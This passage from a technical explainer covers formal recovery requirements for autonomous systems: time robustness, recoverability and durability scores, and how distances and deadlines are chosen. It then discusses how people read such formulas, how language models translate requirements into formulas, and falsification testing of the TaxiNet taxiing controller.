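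Successful runs can be just as hard to tell apart. Donzé and Maler draw three signals that must become positive at some point during a given interval. The first is positive for much of the interval, the second has one short spike, and the third becomes positive just before the interval ends. All three reach the same peak, so they have the same robustness, although a slight delay would make the third fail.

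### Margins in time

Donzé and Maler define *time robustness* to measure such delays. At any moment, a comparison's "right" time robustness is how long it will keep its present truth value, and its "left" time robustness is how long it has already had that value. Both are positive if the comparison is true and negative if it is false. The rules for "and", "always" and the other operators then work as before, with seconds in place of metres.

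Formula (4) has a left time robustness of 0 on the first run, because the lasting stay begins at second 6, the latest start allowed, and a one-second delay would violate the requirement. The formula's right time robustness is 2, because the aircraft stays inside for two more seconds after the four required samples. The verdict therefore would not change if everything happened less than two seconds earlier.

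Donzé and Maler also combine the two kinds of margin. They choose a margin in space, count the comparison as true only where the trace has at least that margin, and calculate the time robustness of the result. For example, if the aircraft in the first run must be at least 0.6 m inside the tolerance, its long stay shrinks from seconds 6–11 to seconds 7–11. Repeating this for many margins gives a curve that shows how much time robustness decreases as the required margin in space grows.

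Chen and colleagues found time robustness unsuitable for measuring recovery in sampled data. At second 2 of the first run the aircraft is outside and about to return, and at second 4 it is inside and about to leave. The right time robustness of φ is 0 at both moments, so it can't distinguish a recovery from a new violation.

### Two numbers for each recovery

Chen and colleagues instead score formula (5) with two numbers. Recoverability is how long before the deadline the system returns, and durability is how much longer than the required minimum it stays. In the first run, the aircraft returns after 3 seconds, which is 3 seconds before the deadline, and stays for 2 seconds, which is 2 seconds too short, so it scores (3, −2). If the system never returns, the calculation uses the length of the recording as the return time and zero as the length of the stay.

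The pairs separate the three runs that had the same robustness:

| Run | Robustness of (5) | Recoverability, durability |
|---|---|---|
| Returns at second 3, overshoots at second 5 | −0.2 m | (3, −2) |
| Returns at second 7, stays for 6 seconds | −0.2 m | (−1, 2) |
| Stays 1.7 m from the centreline | −0.2 m | (−9, −4) |

Chen and colleagues rank pairs in two steps. They first add 1 for each positive number in a pair and subtract 1 for each negative one, ignoring zeros, and the pair with the higher total ranks higher. If the totals are equal, a pair ranks higher only if it is at least as good on both numbers and better on at least one. The first step ensures that (1, 1), which meets both limits, ranks above (−2, 3), which misses the deadline. The pairs (2, 5) and (3, 3) can't be ranked against each other because the first lasts longer and the second recovers sooner. The first two runs in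 the table can't be ranked against each other either, although both rank above the third.

The first step does not depend on how large the numbers are, so a recovery that misses both limits by one second, scoring (−1, −1), ranks below one that comes 100 seconds late and then lasts a second longer than required, scoring (−100, 1). An engineer who cares mainly about long delays would want a different order.

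When a requirement covers many moments, its score can contain several pairs. For "always", the score keeps the worst pairs from all moments, and for "eventually" it keeps the best. Chen and colleagues' example from the previous section has a third pair, (−2, 3) at time 13, in addition to (−1, 2) and (1, −1). None of the three ranks below another, so the score is the set of all three. Reducing it to one pair would require deciding how many seconds of holding time make up for a second of delay, and Chen and colleagues leave that decision to the user.

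They prove that the scores agree with the ordinary verdicts in two cases. The requirement is true if a pair in the set has no negative number and at least one positive number, and false if a pair has no positive number and at least one negative number. The theorem doesn't cover pairs with mixed signs or two zeros. This gap is unavoidable for mixed signs, because "not" reverses the signs of both numbers. On the first run, formula (5) scores (3, −2) and is false, while its negation scores (−3, 2) and is true. Formula (5) itself is true exactly when neither number is negative, so its verdict can always be read from its score.

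### A drone and a flock

Chen and colleagues calculated these scores for two simulations, neither of which used a learned controller. The first is the delivery drone's flight from the previous section, sampled 20 times per second, with the same two limits of 4 seconds. The drone must stay below its height limit and at least 1.5 m from the nearest building. Its load makes it spiral as it climbs, and it repeatedly comes within 1.5 m of a building.

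The score depends heavily on the choice of φ, the property to recover. If φ is the whole rule, "always at least 1.5 m away", the result is (−73.3, 48.7), because the rule first becomes true at 77.3 seconds, when the last violation ends. The drone need not have been too close for all of that time. If φ is just "at least 1.5 m away now" and the recovery formula applies at every moment, the result is the set {(−0.25, 5.8), (4, −4)}. The first pair comes from a moment when the drone took 4.25 seconds to regain its distance, a quarter of a second too long, and then kept it for 9.8 seconds. The second pair comes from the last sample and reflects only the end of the recording.

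The drone also had to hover within 1 m of two delivery points. At the second point, the hover had to begin within 65 seconds and last 3 seconds. When this whole rule is treated as the property to recover, it scores (−0.2, 65.05). The rule is false at the start of the run and becomes true at 4.2 seconds, so the successful hover began at 69.2 seconds. The delivery was 4.2 seconds late, 0.2 seconds more than the 4-second recovery deadline allowed.

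Scoring "within 1 m of the point now" at each moment shows why. In their text, Chen and colleagues give three pairs for this case, (3.95, −1.35), (4, −1.4) and (−0.2, 3.05), but their table lists only the last. By their times and definitions, the drone first reached the point at about 61.5 seconds, which was early enough, but stayed for only 2.65 of the required three seconds. It came back at 69.2 seconds and stayed for about seven.

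The second simulation lasts 500 seconds and follows 30 agents that move as a flock according to fixed rules. Both limits are 30 seconds. Random displacements of up to 20 m disturb 20 of the agents during three 50-second periods, which start at 100, 250 and 400 seconds. The flock may break up, but one requirement is that it be in one piece at some moment in every 60 seconds. It is in one piece when a chain of neighbours less than 25 m apart links all the agents.

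This whole rule scores (−239.3, 200.7) because it first becomes true at 269.3 seconds. Applying the recovery formula to "in one piece now" gives {(−42.7, 17.2), (30, −30)}. The second pair is again caused by the end of the recording. The first pair comes from 130.2 seconds, during the first disturbance. From then, the flock took 72.7 seconds to reunite and held together for 47.2 seconds, until the 250.1-second mark, almost exactly when the next disturbance began. The durability of 17.2 seconds therefore reflects the schedule of disturbances more than how well the flock holds together.

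The flock reunited after repeated disturbances, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the flocking model is resilient to them. But the slowest recovery took more than twice the 30 seconds they had allowed. Each of the two simulations was also run only once, so the scores don't show how often such recoveries succeed.

### Using the scores to choose actions

Robustness can guide a search for failures and serve as a warning signal during operation. A controller can also be designed to maximise it. One way is *model predictive control*, in which the controller uses a model of the machine to plan a sequence of actions, carries out the first one and then plans again.

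Robustness is awkward to optimise because its minimum and maximum let a single sample determine the result. On the first run, formula (4)'s robustness of 0.5 m comes from the error at second 6, so steering closer to the centreline during the next three seconds would not increase it. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016) developed a version based on averages and included it in the objective that the controller minimises. If the formula contains no "or", the planning problem becomes a convex quadratic program, which computers can solve efficiently.

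ResilienC, a resilient control system by Chen and colleagues, instead maximises recoverability and durability for machines with linear equations of motion. It uses a variable to record whether φ is true at each step of a possible plan, then computes the two scores from these records with counters that run backwards from the end of the plan. On the first aircraft run, the recovery counter is 1 at second 2, 2 at second 1 and 3 at second 0. The value at second 0 is the time the aircraft took to return, in seconds.

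The program then searches for the plan with the best durability, starting with almost no limit on recoverability. It records the result, requires a recovery at least one step earlier, and searches again until no earlier recovery is possible. Discarding any plan that ranks below another leaves the complete set of best pairs. A separate rule picks one pair, and the machine carries out the first action of the corresponding plan.

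They tested this on a car that starts outside its lane and has 1.8 seconds to return and 2.5 seconds to stay. The set of best plans contained three:

| Time to return | Length of stay | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 4.0 s | (−0.2, 1.5) |
| 1.7 s | 0.3 s | (0.1, −2.2) |
| 1.6 s | 0.2 s | (0.2, −2.3) |

Each plan misses one of the limits, and because the search is exact, no plan could have met both with time to spare on either. Chen and colleagues then let the controller drive, replanning at each step. A rule that always chose the fastest recovery ended with (0.3, −2.1), and one that always chose the longest stay ended with (−0.2, 1.5). A third rule, which favoured whichever objective was harder to achieve at the time, got (0, −1.9). The car returned to the lane half a second sooner under the first rule than under the second, but it left again after 0.4 seconds instead of 4.

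They also prove that maximising right time robustness is a special case of their problem. If a plan can satisfy φ from the start, the plan with the highest time robustness keeps φ true for as long as possible, so it has both the best possible recoverability and the best possible durability. The two approaches differ when the car starts outside its lane and recoverability has to be traded against durability.

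Planning took 78 milliseconds per 100-millisecond step for the car, and 11.5 seconds per step for two delivery robots that had to manage their batteries as well as their deadlines. Chen and colleagues suggest training a neural network to imitate the planner's decisions, which would be much faster. But the network would only approximate the planner's choices, so the exact search would no longer guarantee each action.

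Reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from rewards, doesn't need a model of the machine. Using robustness as the reward causes a different problem, because standard methods assume that the reward depends only on the current state, while a recovery requirement depends on the past. For example, an aircraft 2 m from the centreline may have left the tolerance a second ago or be well past the deadline for returning.

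*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) solves this by giving the learner a memory built from the formula. A *reward machine* is a program that tracks progress on a task and issues the rewards. In the paper's example, a system has to return to a target region within one time unit of leaving it. The machine starts a clock when the system leaves. If the system returns in time, that obligation moves to a state that earns rewards from then on, but if it returns late, the obligation moves to a state that never earns them. The learner sees the clocks along with the ordinary state, so it no longer needs the full history.

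The reward also depends on how far a position is inside the boundary. The machine treats each position as slightly uncertain, so in this example a position 0.1 inside the boundary counts as 60% inside, and one at least 0.5 inside counts fully. The learner therefore gets more reward by staying well inside the boundary. Bozkurt and colleagues scale the rewards to a maximum total of 1 and show that a controller whose expected total is exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

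Tests of the method used five simulated machines: a cart with a pole and four robotic arms or hands. A single horizontal position, scaled to suit each machine, had to go above 3 and later below −3 while staying between −6 and 6. In the full version of the task, it also had to return to the central region between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit to either side. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps.

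The comparison controllers used the same learning algorithm, but their reward at each step was the robustness of the formula. Some received the last 5, 50 or 500 positions as additional input, and another had a recurrent network, which can learn what to remember. Bozkurt and colleagues trained every controller for 400,000 steps with five random seeds. They measured how often each one satisfied the formula over 100 test episodes, and its average robustness, counting negative values as zero.

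Without the 30-step limit, the reward machines quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 100%, and the other methods came close on only one of the five machines. With the limit, the reward machines still reached perfect or nearly perfect rates, while the other methods did much worse. Replacing the gradual boundary with a sharp one left the satisfaction rate about the same but generally made the margins smaller. The gradual boundary seems to improve the quality of the behaviour more than the success rate.

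The experiment doesn't show which part of the method made the difference, because the comparison controllers had neither the clocks nor the new reward. A controller with the clocks and a robustness reward would have helped to separate their effects. The memory was also limited to 50 entries in these tests, and a formula that creates many overlapping deadlines could fill it. Once it is full, the machine treats any further obligation as failed.

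The 30-step task has no holding time either. A robotic arm that swings through the central region on its way from one side to the other meets the deadline for the first visit. The results therefore show that the method can teach a controller to return in time, but not whether it can teach one to stay.

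## Where do the distance and the deadline come from, and do people read the formula correctly?

Papers on taxiing an aircraft by camera set different limits on how far it may stray. Fremont and colleagues used Boeing's limit of 1.5 m. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* allows 2 m, which it gives as the maximum acceptable for its application and type of aircraft. Its industrial partners got their performance objectives by asking professional pilots. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses 8 m, because an aircraft further out has left the taxiway. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, give no number and require only that the offset stay within "a specified threshold".

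The 8 m figure is a hard outer limit, like D in the full formula, while the other two are tolerances. Those two tolerances may not be measured from the same part of the aircraft. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* measures the offset from the nose wheel, whereas *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) measures it from the long axis of the aircraft's body. If the nose wheel is 5 m ahead of the main wheels and the aircraft points 10° away from the runway's direction, the nose wheel is 5 × sin 10° ≈ 0.9 m further to one side than the midpoint of the main wheels. That is more than the half metre between Boeing's tolerance and the pilots', so a requirement has to specify both the distance and the point on the aircraft from which it is measured.

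### Working back from the edge of the pavement

The tolerance exists to prevent a worse event, which in Denney and Pai's example is an aircraft running off the side of a runway. The aircraft is taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk when a controller fault or a hidden centreline marking causes it to exceed its allowed offset. If nothing stops it, it runs off the side. Several safeguards, such as switching to a backup controller, should keep the aircraft within the offset, and emergency braking is used if they fail.

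Regulators usually state the acceptable risk for the last event in such a chain, for example one runway overrun per million taxi operations. Engineers then divide this allowance among the earlier events and the safeguards. A tolerance derived this way is supported by an argument that the remaining safeguards still have enough room to work at that distance.

The geometry also limits the deadline. Suppose the aircraft's sideways speed never exceeds u. If it is outside the tolerance for α seconds, it can spend at most half of that time moving away, because it needs at least as long to come back. It therefore strays at most uα/2 beyond the tolerance d, and it stays within the outer limit D if

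α ≤ 2(D − d) / u

If D = 8 m and d = 2 m, an aircraft travelling at 25 knots (about 12.9 m/s) and never pointing more than 5° off the runway's direction moves sideways at no more than 1.1 m/s, so any deadline up to about 10.7 seconds keeps it on the pavement. If it can point 10° off, the limit falls to 5.4 seconds. The distance and the deadline also affect each other. Reducing the tolerance d to 1.5 m raises the 5° limit to 11.6 seconds, because the aircraft has more room between the tolerance and the edge.

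People may later loosen a limit that was well founded. Denney and Pai describe how an airport that wants to move more aircraft might accept wider offsets in good weather, see no accidents and keep doing so. They call this practical drift and illustrate it with invented figures. The probability of an overrun starts at 1.6 in 100,000. If the system waits longer before it stops relying on the neural network, the probability rises to 2.4 in 100,000, which is still in the same risk category. If the airport also accepts a wider offset, so that emergency braking starts later, the probability reaches 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the original and above the target.

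The change would take a long time to notice in operation, because at 24 overruns in 100,000 taxi operations there is a 79% chance of seeing none in a thousand. The calculation doesn't include the offset in metres. The wider offset affects it only through the emergency braking, which Denney and Pai now expect to work about 96% of the time. To justify a particular tolerance, an engineer would also need to know how the chance of stopping in time depends on where the braking begins.

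### What the aircraft can manage

The deadline must be short enough to avoid the hazard and long enough for the machine to meet it. Fremont and colleagues chose starting positions from which ten seconds would be enough. An aircraft starting 8 m from the centreline has to move 6.5 m sideways to come within the tolerance. At 5 m/s, it would have to point about 7.5° towards the centreline for the whole ten seconds, or at a steeper angle if it took longer to turn at the start.

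They also repeated the failed runs with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimates, and every run met the requirement. The aircraft and its handwritten steering law could therefore recover by the deadline, and the failures came from the network.

This procedure fits the test conditions to the deadline. It shows that recovery within ten seconds is achievable from those starts, but ten seconds may still be too long for safety. If the fastest possible recovery takes longer than is safe, no value of α will work, and the engineers have to change the machine or restrict its operating conditions.

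### How long can the commands be wrong?

A deadline can also come from how long a machine can tolerate bad commands. In *Fault Tolerance and the Five-Second Rule*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2015) propose this approach for machines that several networked computers control together. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who defined recoverability and durability.) They use the term *bounded-time recovery* for the requirement that a system produce wrong outputs for at most R seconds after a fault, and then work correctly again.

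Their argument rests on inertia. An aircraft already copes with turbulence, so a short burst of wrong commands won't push it outside its safe flight conditions. Other machines have a similar tolerance. A tank of liquid, for example, can absorb some heat before its temperature changes much.

The definition requires the outputs to be correct throughout any interval [t₁, t₂] if no new fault has appeared since R seconds before t₁. With R = 0, the system has to hide every fault completely, which is the aim of many existing methods. With no limit on R, it only has to recover eventually. Values in between require fewer spare computers than complete hiding, because detecting a fault takes fewer than outvoting it.

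An attacker can exploit an R that is too long. Suppose damage occurs after D seconds without correct outputs (here D is a time, not the outer limit on distance). If R equals D, an attacker who controls three computers can make them fail one after another, each as soon as the system has recovered from the last, and so keep the outputs wrong for three times as long as the machine can tolerate. Chen, Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend R = D/f, where f is the largest number of computers that might fail. If a machine can tolerate 6 seconds without correct outputs and up to three computers might fail, R would be 2 seconds. A later paper, *REBOUND*, uses bounded-time recovery to defend distributed systems against attacks.

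R limits how long the commands can be wrong, while α limits how long the machine can be outside the tolerance. For example, if wrong commands turn an aircraft 10° away from the centreline at 5 m/s, it drifts sideways at about 0.87 m/s and takes 1.7 seconds to leave a 1.5 m tolerance. An error shorter than that doesn't break the requirement. After a 3-second error, the aircraft is 2.6 m from the centreline and has been outside the tolerance for 1.3 seconds. Returning at the same angle takes about another 1.3 seconds, plus the time needed to turn. In this case, R = 3 seconds therefore corresponds to an α of at least 2.5 seconds.

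The five-second rule also assumes that the system can find the fault and stop using the computer responsible. Chen, Xiao and colleagues propose running copies of each task on different computers and comparing the results. This works for a broken or hijacked computer, but probably not for a neural network that misclassifies a shadow. Asaadi and colleagues point out that a trained network of this kind always gives the same output for the same image. Two copies given the same image would therefore produce the same wrong output, and the error would last as long as the shadow stayed in view.

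### When a legal duty names no distance

Some requirements begin as law, and a law may be vague on purpose. A driver's duty of care includes keeping a safe distance from the car in front, but that distance is not defined in metres, so anyone who turns the duty into a formula has to decide what counts as safe.

The RSS driving rules show how much such a decision matters. In the earlier example of two cars at 20 m/s, the safe distance was about 55 m, assuming the rear car responds within half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The distance rises to 84 m if only the response time changes, to one second, and falls to 34 m if only the minimum braking changes, to 6 m/s². A car following at 45 m breaks the rule under the first two sets of values but obeys it under the third.

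These values depend on how quickly a car can react, how well its brakes work and how much risk a society accepts from traffic, so they can't be derived from the words "duty of care". The formula makes the choice of values visible, which is better than leaving it to each programmer, but it isn't evidence that the choice was right.

### Finding the numbers in recorded runs

If nobody can supply the distance or the deadline, engineers can use *requirement mining* to find them in data. They fix the shape of a formula, leave some of its numbers open, and have a program search for the tightest values for which the recorded runs satisfy the formula.

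The example run shows how this works. Take formula (4), "by the deadline, the start of a stay of at least four seconds", and leave the tolerance and the deadline open. For each deadline, the smallest tolerance that the run satisfies is:

| Deadline α (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–5 | 6 | 7 | 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest tolerance d (m) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

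With a deadline of 6 seconds, for instance, the best four-second stay covers seconds 6 to 9, and its largest error is 1.0 m. A shorter deadline requires a wider tolerance, so no single requirement is the tightest. Someone has to fix either the deadline or the tolerance, or say how to trade one against the other.

The search is easy for formula (4) because a run that satisfies it at one tolerance also satisfies it at any wider one. A program can try a value in the middle of the range, discard the half that can't contain the answer and repeat. This shortcut doesn't work for formula (5), which considers only the first return. With a deadline of 7 seconds, the example run satisfies formula (5) for a tolerance of 0.9 m, violates it for 1.5 m and satisfies it again for 1.8 m. At 0.9 m, the aircraft doesn't count as back until second 7, and then it stays. At 1.5 m, it counts as back at second 3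 and overshoots two seconds later. At 1.8 m, the overshoot is within the tolerance. A program that discards half the range at each step could miss one of the solutions.

Mined numbers describe what a system did, so a worse system gets an easier requirement. If the tolerance is 1.5 m, the example run gives a deadline of 6 seconds. Adding the slow run from the previous section, which came within the tolerance at second 7, raises the deadline to 7 seconds. The effect would be larger with TaxiNet. Fremont and colleagues found that the original version typically veered about 30 m beyond the tolerance on a stretch of runway near an intersection. A program that mined a tolerance from those runs would return more than 30 m, a distance at which the aircraft is no longer on the runway.

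Leaving out the bad runs would avoid this, but deciding which runs are bad already takes a requirement. Mining is more useful for checking numbers that come from elsewhere. If pilots ask for 2 m and the recorded runs never exceed 0.6 m, the system has some margin, and a sudden rise to 1.8 m would deserve attention even though the requirement allows it.

A mined formula can also be hard to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, reproduce one that a program inferred from data. Part of it is G[470,491] (z < 1.69), meaning that the quantity z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. The program set these numbers to fit the recordings, and the formula does not show what would go wrong at 1.70.

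### How well people read the formulas

A common argument for temporal logic is that people can understand it, unlike the inside of a neural network. Siu and colleagues searched for papers that make this claim and found 25, none of which had tested it on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

The experiment had 62 adult participants, some from the general public and some from research groups that work on formal methods. In each question, they saw a starting position in a grid-based game of capture the flag and an STL formula that restricted the blue team's plans. They had to judge whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win. They could answer "yes", "no, because some permitted plans lose" or "no, because no plan can satisfy the formula". Everyone received an explanation of the notation, practised with feedback and then answered 30 questions, earning money for each correct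 answer.

Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This is better than the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers, but slightly worse than always answering "yes", which would have scored about 50% because half of the formulas were valid.

Participants mostly erred by accepting formulas that permitted a losing plan. They were wrong about these formulas more often than right, although they judged valid formulas correctly more often than not. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan that fitted the formula and looked no further. The equivalent mistake for formula (4) would be to picture an aircraft that returns smoothly and conclude that the formula ensures safety. The formula also permits an aircraft to return, stay for four seconds and then leave the runway, but thinking of that case takes a different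 kind of effort.

Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly (its rank correlation with the score was 0.28). The 13 participants who were familiar with them were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. Spelling out the symbols in English or arranging the formula as a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy, although many participants preferred the English version. The length of the formulas had no significant effect either, perhaps because all of them were fairly short.

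The task was harder than reading a formula and saying what it means, because participants also had to work out its consequences for the game. Most of them were also beginners. In an earlier study, Greenman and others asked students and researchers who already knew a related logic an easier question, whether a given trace satisfies a formula, and these participants did better. But when Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that one group was not significantly more often right than wrong on traces that violated the formula. Spotting violations seems to be the difficult part, even for trained readers.

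Siu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, two ideas: showing people several formulas and asking which is valid, or showing example runs next to each formula. Example runs are easy to try with a recovery requirement, since a run can be as short as 16 numbers.

### Translation by language models

Engineers who don't know temporal logic can now ask a language model to write the formula. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) tested seven Qwen models on 500 requirements that experts had written for cars, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes. On a single attempt, the smallest model got 6.8% right and the best got 89.0%.

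These rates don't carry over directly to ordinary use, because the experts deliberately chose difficult cases for a third of the test. In 43 of these cases, the requirement left out something essential, such as a threshold or a time limit. A model that can't guess what is missing can score at most 91.4% on a single attempt. Much of the best model's error may therefore come from gaps in the requirements.

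Ye and Yin add a feedback loop to deal with both problems. After the model writes a formula, another component describes it in plain language. This component never sees the original requirement, so it can't silently correct the formula to match. The user compares the description with what they meant and either accepts it or explains what is wrong, for up to ten rounds. In the large test, where other language models acted as the user, the four strongest translators reached 98.0% to 99.2% with this feedback.

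That figure is the share of cases in which the automated user accepted a formula, sometimes wrongly. Experts checked 634 accepted formulas and found only five errors. Accuracy also depended on the content of the feedback. When the automated user only rejected the formula and asked for another attempt, accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for the two strongest models in that comparison and 26 points lower for the two weakest.

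Some of the mistakes are ones that would ruin a recovery requirement. For the instruction that a blind must remain closed for the next five minutes, one of the small models wrote F[0,300], which only requires the blind to be closed at some moment. Another instruction said that any time a vehicle reaches a parking zone, its parking planner must become active within 2 seconds. The model wrote

G[0,2] (in zone → planner active)

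which applies only to the first two seconds of the run and then demands an immediate response. The same slip would turn formula (3), "whenever the aircraft is outside, it is inside at some moment in the next 6 seconds", into G[0,6] (¬φ → φ). Since "if outside, then inside" is true only when the aircraft is inside, this would forbid any excursion in the first six seconds and permit everything afterwards.

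Formulas with one time limit inside another, as in most recovery requirements, were somewhat harder. On 81 such cases, the four strongest models reached between 91.4% and 98.8% with feedback. The remaining errors were mainly about which event a time limit starts from and how much of the formula an operator covers. A formula with one of these errors can still contain every number from the original requirement, so checking only the numbers won't reveal the mistake.

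When a requirement is missing a number, the loop asks the user for it. The translator isn't supposed to invent a deadline or suggest one in its question. In the automated tests, the answer was always available because an expert had already written a complete version of each requirement. But an engineer who has written "return promptly to the centreline" may not know the deadline, and would have to work it out from information about the pavement, the aircraft and the pilots.

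Ye and Yin also tried the loop with real people, who worked through 40 requirements with each of the seven models. With the four strongest models, they accepted a formula in 154 of 160 sessions. These acceptances are weaker evidence than the experts' check, because people may be inclined to say yes, as participants in the capture-the-flag experiment were. That inclination could lead to more wrong formulas being accepted. When Ye and Yin made the automated user accept 10% of wrong formulas, the share of cases that appeared to succeed with a medium-sized model rose to 92.0%, while the share of correct formulas fell from 76.0% to 62.5%. For the strongest model, the share of correct formulas fell by only 2.1 points, because it produced fewer wrong formulas.

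## How is a learned controller tested against the requirement in simulation?

Engineers usually test a learned controller by *falsification*, a search for a simulated situation in which the system violates its requirement. The search needs a simulator and a formula for the requirement, but no knowledge of how the network turns an image into an estimate, so it works for both a network with 32 units and one with two million parameters.

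### How the search works

The engineers first list the quantities that can differ from one test to the next and give each a range. For a taxiing aircraft, these might be the starting position, the time of day and the weather. One value for each quantity defines one test. A program then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a value for each quantity.
2. Simulate the closed loop with these values and record the trace.
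3. Compute the robustness, which is negative if the trace violates the formula.
4. Use the results so far to choose the next values.

The search ends when a run has negative robustness or when the program has used up its allotted simulations.

In an invented example, an aircraft passes a test at 11 am with a robustness of 0.9 m and another at 9 am with 0.3 m. The 9 am run came closer to failing, so the program tries 7 am next and gets −0.6 m, a violation. With only true-or-false verdicts, the program would have had no reason to try an earlier hour, because the first two runs both passed.

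*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) states the task as an optimisation problem. Let M(x₀, u) be the trace that the model M produces from the starting state x₀ and the input signal u, and let ρ be its robustness for the formula φ. The program looks for

the minimum over x₀ and u of ρ(φ, M(x₀, u))

and any value below zero is a violation. The minimum is hard to find because robustness is built from minimums and maximums over time, and the simulated machine is complicated too. The resulting function has kinks and many separate low points, so most tools use heuristic methods that don't need its slope.

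VerifAI, a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, automates this loop. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Seshia, Torfah and colleagues, 2021) divides VerifAI's sampling methods into passive and active. Passive methods ignore earlier results. They include uniform random sampling and the Halton sequence, which spreads tests evenly over the ranges. Active methods follow the fourth step above. Cross-entropy sampling, for example, gradually raises the probability of choosing the kinds of test that failed.

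VerifAI works with Scenic, a programming language for describing scenarios. A Scenic program gives each quantity a probability distribution and can add constraints, such as one that rules out heavy rain from a clear sky.

### TaxiNet in 4,000 simulated runs

Fremont and colleagues used both tools to test TaxiNet in the X-Plane flight simulator, which rendered the camera images and simulated the aircraft's motion. At first, Boeing didn't tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they couldn't aim their tests at known gaps in the training data.

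Six values defined each test: distance along the runway, sideways offset, direction, time of day, cloud type and amount of rain. The Scenic program drew them from the operating regime described earlier. It spread the starts evenly over the first 2,000 m of the runway and included no rain in two thirds of the tests.

TaxiNet satisfied the weakened requirement, which allows a ten-second grace period, in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 randomly chosen runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of all runs. Failures were common enough that the researchers didn't need an active search to find them, but they still needed to know what the failures had in common.

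Plots of the runs' robustness against each of the six values showed that TaxiNet did well in the late morning but failed consistently in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also failed in runs that started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the centreline and edge markings.

The effect of clouds depended on the time of day. At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did much worse under the clear sky. Brightness couldn't be the reason, because TaxiNet did very well at noon. When the researchers compared images from different hours, they noticed that the aircraft's own shadow, which clouds make much fainter, enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon.

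To test this explanation, they fixed the aircraft's starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day. They ran this series once with shadows and once with shadows switched off in the simulator. The robustness rose and fell sharply through the afternoon in the first series, but these swings disappeared in the second. This is stronger evidence than the plots, because only the shadows differed between the two series.

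The earlier repeat runs with true positions showed that the network's estimates caused every failure, but the steering law affects how much harm a wrong estimate does. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) compares steering laws for a taxiing aircraft whose position estimates may be wrong. A law that reacts too strongly to cross-track error overcorrects when the estimate is wrong and can steer the aircraft off the runway. One that reacts too strongly to heading error can let the aircraft drift from the centreline while the estimates show it aligned. Engineers can therefore reduce some failures by adjusting only the steering law.

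### Retraining on new images

Fremont and colleagues retrained the network on new training sets of the same size as the original. To build them, they drew situations from a Scenic program and took one image of each. They used the Halton sequence for the "even" set below. For the "targeted" set, they took 50% of the images from the 1,200–1,600 m stretch around the intersection, up from 20%, and 35% from the first 400 m, also up from 20%.

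| Version | Runs that satisfied the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random images | 82% | 3.9% |
| Even images | 83% | 0.6% |
| Targeted images | 86% | 0.5% |

Training on varied images removed the dependence on time of day and cloud but didn't fix the problem at the intersection. Even the targeted version typically strayed several metres from the centreline there, although it rarely left the runway. It also did worse than the other two retrained versions on the rest of the runway.

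A simpler idea is to add images of the failures to the existing training set. The researchers took the version trained on random images, enlarged its training set by 20% and trained it further. Adding more random images raised the overall success rate from 82% to 85%. Adding images from situations that cross-entropy sampling had identified as likely failures left it at 82%. Adding only images from the intersection, where the worst failures occurred, lowered it to 73%. The network may have lost accuracy elsewhere as it adapted to the intersection, which also happened to a lesser extent with the targeted version.

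The same Scenic program produced the random training images and the tests, so the 82% describes performance in the kind of situation the network was trained on. It doesn't show how well it would perform at another airport. Fremont and colleagues call TaxiNet a simple prototype and say a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

The results above are from 2020. The 2026 paper *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* tests a network that performs emergency braking from camera images. A small trained image generator replaces the camera. The procedure divides the possible starting states into cells and simulates many combinations of starting state and image conditions, such as lighting, in each cell. It recalculates apparent failures with higher numerical precision and marks the whole cell unsafe if one is confirmed. Here too,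 plain uniform sampling finds most of the failing runs.

The procedure attempts a proof for the cells in which it finds no failure. It either found a failure or completed a proof for every cell in a greyscale version of the task, and for over 80% of the starting states in a colour version. Both figures include cells in which the system fails, so they can't be compared with TaxiNet's 86%.

### Reading the percentages

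A success rate depends on which situations the engineers test and how often each one comes up. Suppose a version of TaxiNet passes 90% of the tests that start away from the intersection and 10% of those that start between 1,350 and 1,500 m. If the starting points are spread evenly over 2,000 m, 7.5% of them lie in the difficult stretch, and the overall rate is

0.925 × 90% + 0.075 × 10% = 84%

If half of the tests start in that stretch, the same network's success rate drops to 50%. Neither figure is the system's "true" success rate. Tests can estimate how often it will fail at a particular airport only if they match that airport's starting points, hours and weather. TaxiNet's tests also included many starts that would be rare in operation, such as 8 m off the centreline and pointing 30° away from it, so its 45% failure rate doesn't mean that 45% of ordinary taxi runs would fail.

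Chance also affects these rates, though less when there are many runs. With 4,000 independent runs and a rate of 55.2%, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus about 1.5 percentage points. If each retrained version also had about 4,000 runs, the difference between 82% and 83% could easily be luck, but the difference between 83% and 86% could not. The difference between 0.6% and 0.5% leaving the runway is also too small to matter, at about 24 runs against 20. The drop from 3.9% to 0.6% is far too large to be chance.

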